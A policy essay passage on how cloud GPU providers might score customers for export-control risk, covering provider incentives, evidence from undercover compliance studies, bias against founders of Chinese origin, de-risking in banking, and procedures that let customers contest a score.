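A customer renting 10,000 H100s pays about $158 million a year at the price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per chip per hour. A salesperson who has spent months negotiating that contract will not want to hear that the customer's parent company needs more investigation. A smaller chip-rental company may depend on a handful of such contracts. CoreWeave, one of the largest of these companies, told investors in 2025 that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its revenue the year before. Microsoft is not suspected of being a front, but a provider with one dominant customer would find it very hard to turn that customer away.

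Pay can affect this kind of judgment. Cole et al. (2011) paid bank loan officers in India to assess real loan applications under randomly assigned incentives, and collected 14,675 decisions. Officers who earned more for making more loans approved a greater share of applications, and their loans were worse on average. Officers who lost money when a loan failed put more effort into screening and made more profitable decisions. A provider that pays its sales staff by contract value should therefore probably have someone else judge a customer's risk.

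Penalties, however, give providers a reason to be stricter. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement and parallel guilty plea that cost an exporter $140 million, in the first such case to rest on "reason to know", which includes awareness of a high probability, rather than on actual knowledge. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*, an official told companies that the agency planned larger penalties where red flags were present or exporters had not done enough due diligence.

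The two pressures don't cancel out, and the same provider could easily be too strict with small customers and too lenient with large ones, who could do more harm. If the provider keeps a fifth of the $158 million as profit, it earns about $32 million a year from the large customer. A provider that cared only about money would keep that account unless it put the chance of a $140 million penalty above about 23 percent. On the same assumptions, a customer with eight chips brings in about $25,000 of profit a year. Some penalties, such as the loss of export privileges, are the same however few chips the customer rented. Refusing every small customer with an unusual address therefore costs the provider little compared with refusing one large customer with a suspicious parent company.

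### The arithmetic of shopping around

A customer that one provider turns away can try another. Suppose each of five providers detects a certain restricted customer 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five detect it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67 percent. With 20 providers, it is about 99 percent. To keep it at 20 percent with five providers, each would have to detect the customer about 96 percent of the time.

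In reality, the providers' mistakes would not be independent. A convincing set of false papers may fool all five, especially if they buy their ownership data from the same screening service. If they always made the same mistakes, the customer would gain nothing by applying to more than one provider, and its chance of acceptance would be 20 percent.

Most cases would fall in between. Suppose 10 percent of restricted customers have papers that every provider accepts, and each provider independently detects 89 percent of the others. Each provider still detects 80 percent of restricted customers overall, but a restricted customer has about a 50 percent chance of getting past at least one provider.

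Providers can also stop a customer from shopping around by warning one another. Suppose the first provider to detect the customer warns the other four before the customer applies to them, and all four act on the warning. The customer then succeeds only if the first provider it tries misses it, which is again a 20 percent chance.

The number of providers a customer can try also depends on the size of its order. A customer that needs 10,000 closely connected chips has few options, while one that wants 300 could try dozens. Customers may also learn from each refusal. A front company told that its parent company could not be verified can improve its documents before the next application, which makes the 67 percent figure too low.

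### Undercover applications to company agents

The best direct evidence on whether firms respond to risk signals comes from *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they asked 3,773 firms that set up shell companies for clients what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required. They sent 7,466 emails to firms in 182 countries.

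The researchers assigned the emails at random, so differences in the replies show the effect of the emails' content. The low-risk consultant came from a rich country with little perceived corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. All asked for confidentiality. International rules required certified identity documents from all applicants and closer scrutiny of the riskier ones.

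These are the results for the international sample, as shares of all emails sent.

| Firm's response | Low risk | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified identity documents | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

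The corruption signals barely changed how often firms offered an anonymous company. The terrorism signals reduced such offers by more than a third, but firms did not ask those applicants for certified documents any more often. Among the firms that replied, 34 percent asked the low-risk consultant for certified documents, compared with 33 percent for the corruption risk and 37 percent for the terrorism risk.

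Silence could be a discreet way of refusing. Findley and colleagues tested this by sending a harmless message to the firms that had never replied, and 91 percent of those in the international sample ignored that too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism-risk emails went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk ones, and because the emails were assigned at random, their content probably caused the gap. Some firms evidently screened applicants by not replying instead of checking them.

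Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer that required no identification. The number was about 12 for the international sample, 11.5 for the low-risk consultant and 18.5 for the terrorism risk. Firms in tax havens were much stricter, with an average of 25.2 compared with 7.8 in rich countries. This matters for a provider whose score adds points for a company registered in the Cayman Islands but none for one registered in Delaware, because the Cayman firm that set up the company is more likely to know who owns it.

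Telling firms about the international rules made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning enforcement by the tax authorities cut anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, so a penalty may work better when it comes from an agency that firms already fear. When offered extra money for confidentiality, fewer firms asked for certified documents (14.2 percent instead of 18.9), but the share that asked for no identification also fell, though that drop could be due to chance.

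### The same test on banks

Banks resemble large cloud companies more closely, since they have compliance departments and face heavy fines. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) approached about 5,000 banks, normally three times each, on behalf of real companies they had set up for the purpose. They registered these companies in places including Australia and New Zealand to represent low risk, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption risk, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for tax havens, and Pakistan for terrorism risk. In some emails they added a sentence, such as one saying that the owner would not reveal his identity. They also set the company's turnover at random to $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

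The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. The terrorism risk and the demand for secrecy led to more refusals and more unanswered emails. They also reduced the share of banks that offered an account with proper identification and the share that offered one without it. Banks seemed to simply accept or reject applicants instead of checking riskier ones more closely. Most of the other signals had little effect. Findley and colleagues had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected many more and much larger effects.

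Turnover made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that money drives leniency. Findley and colleagues think that bank employees follow organizational scripts, which are standard routines that leave little room for judging each customer. That explanation fits the data better than greed does, although an email about a $30 million company is a weak test of how a bank responds when its best client asks for a favor. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) concludes that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high- and low-risk companies, if they did so at all.

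Both experiments may somewhat understate how sensitive firms are to risk. They mainly tested compliance by whether a firm asked for the owner's identity documents, which it should have done for every customer. A bank that asked every applicant for a passport would show no response to risk, even though it had broken no rule. It might also have examined the Pakistani company more closely once it received a full application. The studies are strong evidence that a duty to consider risk does not by itself make firms sort customers by risk at the first contact. They are weaker evidence of how cloud providers monitor customers later, when a provider can compare a customer's use of the chips with its stated purpose.

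### What supervisors find in banks' files

Supervisors can see records that an undercover applicant cannot. In a 2011 review cited by Findley and colleagues, Britain's regulator found that more than half the banks it examined had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks explained that the customers were "very nice" or came from a respectable family. Skipping checks for such reasons is also an override, although no bank would include those reasons in its scoring policy.

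More recent reviews by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the current British regulator, found weaknesses in how firms design their ratings. The FCA's *Risk assessment processes and controls in firms* covers a 2025 review of how firms assess risks across their business and from individual customers. *FCA findings on risk assessment processes and controls*, a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that most firms had a business-wide assessment, but few measured the relevant risks or tailored the assessment to their own business. Some could not adequately explain how they managed the risks they identified. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, adds that some firms focused on "fraud or generic risks" and neglected sanctions, corruption or terrorist financing.

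A cloud provider that adapted a score meant to detect stolen credit cards could give a restricted company with excellent credit a low risk rating.

The FCA also examined the checks themselves, using questionnaires, interviews and tests of customer files, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA review of customer due diligence processes and controls* (2026). GRIP's *FCA puts firms on notice over anti-money-laundering shortfalls* lists the quality of customer risk assessments, practical guidance for staff, recordkeeping and independent assurance among the issues the FCA raised. Reviews like these show why ratings differ between firms, but they do not measure how often two firms would disagree about the same customer.

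### What cloud companies disclose and what they asked for

Large cloud companies describe their customer checks mostly in general terms. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, wrote in a joint letter with other industry groups on the 2024 proposal that many of their members already set requirements for opening accounts, analyze risk from customers' behavior and have processes to detect and stop suspicious activity. Two providers could do all of this and still disagree about three of the four customers in the table.

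Smaller chip-rental firms seem to disclose even less. Their terms of service and sign-up pages may show what a person needs to rent one chip for an hour, but checks on a customer who wants a thousand chips usually happen in private negotiations. Some of these firms may also know less about who uses their machines. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a US provider ignored "market realities" about access to customer information.

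In comments on the proposal, i2Coalition complained that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a compliant "risk-based" program would require. BSA, a software trade group, also wanted better procedural and substantive requirements. CCIA (2024) objected to "prescriptive" reporting on AI models and doubted that the identification program would achieve its aims. These positions can be compatible, because a company can reasonably want both freedom to design its checks and certainty about when it has done enough. It also has an obvious interest in having as few duties as possible.

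Think tanks disagreed about whether to go ahead with the identification requirements. ITIF argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not produced enough evidence to justify the cost and complexity. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, recommended proceeding and refining the requirements with providers so that the checks worked without becoming too expensive.

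### Making scores more consistent

A regulator could begin with a compulsory list of factors. This would stop a provider from ignoring workload because its customers use bare machines, but it would prevent only one of the five changes in the table. Providers could still choose their own weights, cut-offs and overrides. Some would also have to pay for monitoring they do not have, and a factor that was no longer useful would stay in every score until the regulator removed it.

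A published common scorecard would go much further, because providers with the same facts would get the same total. It would also make their mistakes more alike, which can be an advantage. If five providers score independently and each detects 80 percent of restricted customers, 67 percent of the restricted customers who apply to all five will get into at least one. If all five used one scorecard and always reached the same result, they would keep more of these customers out as long as the scorecard detected more than 33 percent. Publication would help customers cheat, but it would have to reduce detection a great deal to cancel that benefit. The benefit is smaller with only two providers, where the common scorecard would have to detect at least 64 percent to match independent scoring. A badly chosen weight would also affect customers everywhere, and there would be no stricter or more lenient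 provider whose results could reveal the error.

A regulator could measure how much providers disagree by sending them all the same 100 invented customer files and comparing the results. The simple agreement rate can be misleading because providers that pass most customers will often agree by chance. If two providers each flag 10 percent of the files at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of them. If they flag the same share but actually agree on 90 percent, they have achieved 8 of the 18 percentage points available above chance, or 44 percent, a measure called Cohen's kappa. Test files are cheap, but employees may take more care with them than with real work, and finished files don't test how well providers find the facts. Undercover applications would test that too, but they would deceive providers and waste some of their time.

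Audits can check whether providers follow their own scores, provided the auditors look at cases as well as policies. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) compared FATF's grades for countries' rules with the behavior of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The grades on identifying company owners explained less than 4 percent of the variation in what firms did, and the grades on customer due diligence explained virtually none. Auditors should therefore reopen a sample of customer files and score them again without seeing the original result. This takes skilled staff, and the cost would be hardest on small providers.

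Penalties will keep pushing providers to refuse customers they are unsure about unless the law protects reasonable mistakes. Morgan Lewis expects data centers to get many subjective judgments wrong and advises them to adopt a protocol that applies the same criteria to every "high probability" case. A safe harbor would protect a provider that followed such a protocol. Similarly, the 2024 proposal would have exempted providers with an approved program to deter abuse from the identification rules. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology asked the government to specify the program's minimum elements, allow time for good-faith efforts to set one up, and give providers due process before revoking an exemption. CCIA thought serious defects in the process could keep companies from obtaining the exemption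 at all. Under any safe harbor, providers may complete the required steps and stop thinking, so the protection should not cover a provider that ignores a red flag it has seen.

Sharing information among providers is the most direct way to stop refused customers from shopping around, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of five providers wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless applicants. If they decide independently, a harmless company that one of them refuses can almost certainly rent from another. If all five act on the first provider's warning, about 1 percent of harmless applicants lose access to all of them. Providers could reduce this harm by sharing the evidence, such as a forged certificate, instead of the verdict, and by letting old warnings expire. A 2001 law already allows US banks to share suspicions about money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Cloud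 providers would probably want similar protection before they warned a competitor about a customer.

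## Opaque scores, mistakes and fair treatment of customers

If five providers turn a harmless company away because of one shared warning, the company may never learn what the warning contained. Some of the providers' reasons for withholding it are good. But even the hypothetical rule that required two signals flagged about 19 harmless customers along with 9 fronts. Whoever designs a score has to decide what to tell those 19 customers and how they can object.

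### The argument over secrecy

Defenders of secret scoring worry most about evasion. A front company that knows it will get a risk point for being new can buy a dormant company with ten years of accounts. If it also knows the cut-off, it can stop disguising itself as soon as its total is low enough. Secrecy also protects investigations, because a customer that learns which payment drew attention can move its money and delete its files. US law forbids banks from telling a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report about that customer.

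Publishing the scoring rules helps evaders more with some signals than with others. A false statement about ownership may take only a forged document. Compute is harder to fake, because a company that rents fewer chips to lower its score really does have fewer chips, unless it splits its order among several accounts. Publishing the weight for compute therefore helps evaders little, but publishing exactly which power readings count as training would show a developer what to disguise. Even secret weights may be discovered, because an evader can apply several times, change one answer each time and work out the weights from the results.

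The main argument for disclosure is that it helps customers catch mistakes. A provider may, for example, confuse two companies with similar names, and the customer is often the only one who would notice. Critics also argue that nobody can follow a rule they don't know. That argument is decisive for section 744.24, since breaking it can bring penalties, but weaker for a score that only selects customers for closer checks, because having a high score is not illegal. Still, a company about to sign a two-year contract would want to know whether taking on a new investor will lead to six weeks of questions.

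As a compromise, providers could publish the factors but not the weights. Honest customers would know which documents to prepare, and front companies would learn little, because they could already guess most of the factors from the red flags the Bureau of Industry and Security has published. But if a provider tells a company only that "parent company" counted against it, the company cannot know that an employee typed in the wrong parent, so the provider would also have to show the customer what it had recorded.

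Even then, nobody outside the provider could see that it had counted one ownership fact twice. A regulator or independent auditor could inspect the weights in confidence. With both additions, the compromise addresses most objections on each side, although customers would have to trust the auditor to notice an unreasonable weight.

### A start-up with Chinese-born founders

Larkfield is a hypothetical start-up, incorporated in Delaware and run from Ohio. Its two founders were born in Chengdu, are now US citizens and own 70 percent of the company. A California venture fund with no Chinese investors owns the rest. Larkfield rents 400 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 6.3 million, to train a model that finds cracks in bridges.

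Larkfield has its headquarters in Ohio and no foreign parent, so it is not a Chinese customer under section 744.24, wherever its founders were born. It gets 3 points on the invented scorecard, 1 for being new and 2 for training, which is below the cut-off of 5.

Suppose the provider also adds 1 point for log-ins from a D:5 country and 1 for a possible match between a director's name and a US restricted list. One founder logs in while visiting her parents in Chengdu. The other has a common name that produces a possible match. The hundred most common surnames cover about 85 percent of people in China, and different Chinese names often look identical in the Latin alphabet, so false matches are likely. Although the provider never asked about anyone's ethnicity, Larkfield now has 5 points and gets enhanced checks, while a rival with the same business and founders from Cleveland stays at 3.

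Both new factors have some use, because someone else may be using the account from Chengdu and the name match may be genuine. But the provider can check the login by asking the founder about her trip and the name match by comparing dates of birth, and it should then remove the points. The unfairness gets worse if the points stay, or if the provider adds more for a founder's Chinese university, a Chinese-language website or a payment from a relative's bank in Shanghai. These facts tend to occur together in people of Chinese origin, so adding points for each one counts origin several times.

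A provider might reply that birthplace does carry information. Suppose 40 percent of fronts for Chinese companies have a Chinese-born founder, compared with 10 percent of other AI start-ups. Having such a founder would then multiply a start-up's odds of being a front by 4, from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000. About 996 of every 1,000 start-ups with a Chinese-born founder would still not be fronts.

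Birthplace is only a rough clue to who controls a company, so it adds little once the provider has checked the owners. The best argument for looking at personal ties is that ownership records can be false. But the provider can look for these ties directly, such as a founder's job at a company on the Entity List or a loan from one. That would also catch a front company whose founders were born in the United States.

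Companies have made this kind of mistake before when trying to comply with export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that it had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports as part of its export checks.

### Which laws would help the start-up

Larkfield's best claim in the United States is probably under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court read "race" to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics but not birthplace alone. Under *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006), the founders could not sue over Larkfield's contract merely because they own the company, but lower courts have let companies sue when they were rejected because of their owners' race. Larkfield would have to prove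 that the provider discriminated intentionally and would otherwise have rented it the chips. The claim would probably fail if the provider had adopted the log-in factor in good faith.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by national origin, among other grounds, and protects business applicants as well as individuals. But it applies only to credit, and a cloud provider that asks for ownership records before renting out chips is not normally making a credit decision.

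Its protection has also narrowed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate-impact claims from its credit regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that these claims let an applicant challenge a neutral policy that fell disproportionately on people of one national origin. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The log-in factor is the kind of neutral policy that such claims address. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the removal. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says state laws have not changed and expects the CFPB's change to matter for some small-business credit.

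The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only individuals. If Larkfield rented from a European provider, its founders could ask what personal data the provider held about them. The GDPR would also strictly limit the provider's use of data revealing their ethnic origin in automated decisions about them. Larkfield itself would not have these protections, but a freelance developer who rented chips in her own name would.

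### How banks dropped whole groups of customers

A provider can avoid the cost of checks and arguments about scores by refusing everyone in an awkward group. In banking this is called de-risking. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* (Rosenberg, 2023) defined it as indiscriminately restricting or ending relationships with broad categories of customers instead of analyzing and managing their risk. The US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after consulting more than three dozen organizations. The Treasury identified profitability as the main factor, partly because compliance costs money. Banks also worried about their reputations and were unsure what regulators expected.

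De-risking most affected smaller money transmitters, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks with few transactions, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* (2023). Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023) notes that immigrant communities often use money transmitters, so a policy about a type of business can burden people of particular origins.

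Davis Polk think Treasury's strategy plays down the government's role in banks' decisions to drop customers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) adds that no bank has paid a penalty for filing too many suspicious activity reports. Treasury and its critics may both be right. Banks drop unprofitable customers, and regulators make some customers unprofitable by punishing leniency much more than excessive caution.

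The clearest numbers come from correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another, often abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and "De-Risking" Issues* reports that the number of active relationships fell by about 20 percent between 2012 and 2019, while the volume of payment messages did not fall. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* puts the decline at about a quarter between 2011 and 2022 and says it has since slowed. Mergers and thin profits could explain some of the decline. Since the volume of messages did not fall, the data suggest that many payments moved to fewer banks, though a small country could lose most of its connections without visibly changing the global total.

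More recently, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest and found policies from 2020 to 2023 that restricted nine sectors, including coal, firearms, private prisons and digital assets. The banks' reasons often concerned reputation more than financial risk, though they often cited financial crime to justify limits on digital assets. The agency conducted the review to carry out a presidential order against "debanking". Its findings are preliminary and do not give the number of customers the banks refused, and it was still reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints.

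The agency also counted extra reviews and approvals as restrictions. By that standard, a cloud provider that ran enhanced checks on every company with a Chinese parent would be restricting a whole class, even if it approved nearly all of them. Treasury's definition is more useful here because it distinguishes providers that go on to assess each company from those that don't.

### Whether cloud providers would do the same

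The same incentives exist in the cloud, at least for small customers. An enhanced check would cost about $2,140 if it took 21.41 hours, the average time banks spend on a suspicious activity report, and staff cost $100 an hour. A company that rents eight H100s for five hours at $1.80 per chip per hour pays $72, and no provider would spend 30 times that to find out who owns it. A company that rents 759 chips for a year at the same rate pays about $12 million, so the cost of the check is trivial.

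Requiring checks only above a minimum amount of compute would remove much of this pressure, because providers would have less reason to refuse small customers. Providers can also limit a customer to a few chips during a check and cut off access immediately if they find a problem, while a bank may be unable to recover a payment.

When chips are scarce, though, a provider with a waiting list loses almost no revenue by refusing an awkward customer, since somebody else will take the chips. Rosenberg warned that de-risking drives activity out of the regulated financial system, and cloud customers could similarly move to providers that US rules do not reach. No comparable count of refused cloud customers seems to exist, so this danger is plausible but has little direct evidence for now.

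### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

US lenders already have to explain their scores. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that rejects a completed consumer application to tell the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. The lender cannot simply reply that the applicant scored too low or failed an internal policy.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, even if their link to repayment is not obvious. It says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If a single fact caused an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

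These notices list factors but not their weights, and they would suit the invented scorecard fairly well. The new Singapore company would learn that its amount of compute, parent company, use of the chips and time in business had affected its score. Larkfield's notice would also list four factors, including the log-ins and the name match, which its founders could explain.

Companies get these notices too. An older rule, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, gave business applicants a right to written reasons. Under the current regulation, a business with revenue of up to $1 million gets nearly the same notice as a consumer. The lender must tell a larger business its decision within a reasonable time, but has to give written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days. The notice rules do not require the lender to hear an appeal, so an applicant who spots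 a mistake may have to apply again.

### Two European rulings on credit scores

In CJEU (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice considered who is responsible for a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

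The Court of Justice disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused applicants with low scores almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to involve a human, give their side and contest the result.

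In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

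Business customers cannot rely on either ruling, but both contain ideas worth adopting. SCHUFA is relevant to a cloud provider that buys risk scores from a screening company. If the provider nearly always follows the score, the screening company should have to explain it, because the provider may be unable to. A score that only starts a human investigation is different because it has less effect on the outcome, but freezing the account in the meantime could still do serious harm.

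Telling customers what would have changed their result is riskier in the cloud than in consumer credit. The provider could safely tell Larkfield that it would have passed without the name match, because a date of birth can disprove the match. But if the provider told a front company that it would have passed with a Canadian parent, the company would know to lie about its parent. This kind of explanation is best kept for facts the provider can verify independently.

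### A procedure for contesting a score

A regulator could combine these models into one procedure and require it for companies as well as individuals. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The provider tells the customer that it has begun a closer check, and which services remain available | 2 working days |
| Reasons | The provider names up to four main factors and shows what it recorded under each | With the notice |
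| Documents | The customer corrects the record or sends the evidence requested | 15 working days |
| Human review | A person outside the sales team, who did not handle the first check, decides and gives written reasons | 10 working days after the documents arrive |
| Appeal | A senior reviewer considers new evidence or claimed errors, once | 20 working days |

Larkfield's founders would send proof of their shareholdings, a date of birth and an explanation of the trip to Chengdu. The provider would then remove 2 points and record the false name match so the software would not flag it again the next month.

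The reviewer needs real power to overrule the score. If a compute tier flags 200 customers, 12 of which are fronts, a reviewer who clears only half of the 200 is still holding back at least 88 harmless companies. Reviews need not add much work. If half of the 200 contest the result and each review takes four hours, the provider needs 400 hours a year for reviews, compared with about 4,300 for the checks themselves.

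Missing a deadline should not lead to automatic approval, because a supplier has to resolve a red flag before proceeding. The case should go to a named senior manager, who must decide it or tell the customer what is causing the delay. If the provider has found no red flag, an existing customer should keep its service in the meantime. If an applicant never sends the documents, the provider can close the application, as US lenders may after requesting them in writing.

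A reviewer also cannot waive a license requirement. If section 744.24 applies, the provider should cite it to the customer, who can contest only the facts, for example by showing that its parent company in Beijing has sold it.

Investigations justify an exception, because the provider may have to withhold its reasons, or even the notice, while police or export officials gather evidence. To keep the exception narrow, officials should make the request in writing, and it should expire after 90 days unless they renew it. A provider that itself suspects a crime should report the suspicion promptly and follow the same time limit. An independent auditor should see the withheld reasons and check whether providers use the exception mostly against customers of one nationality.
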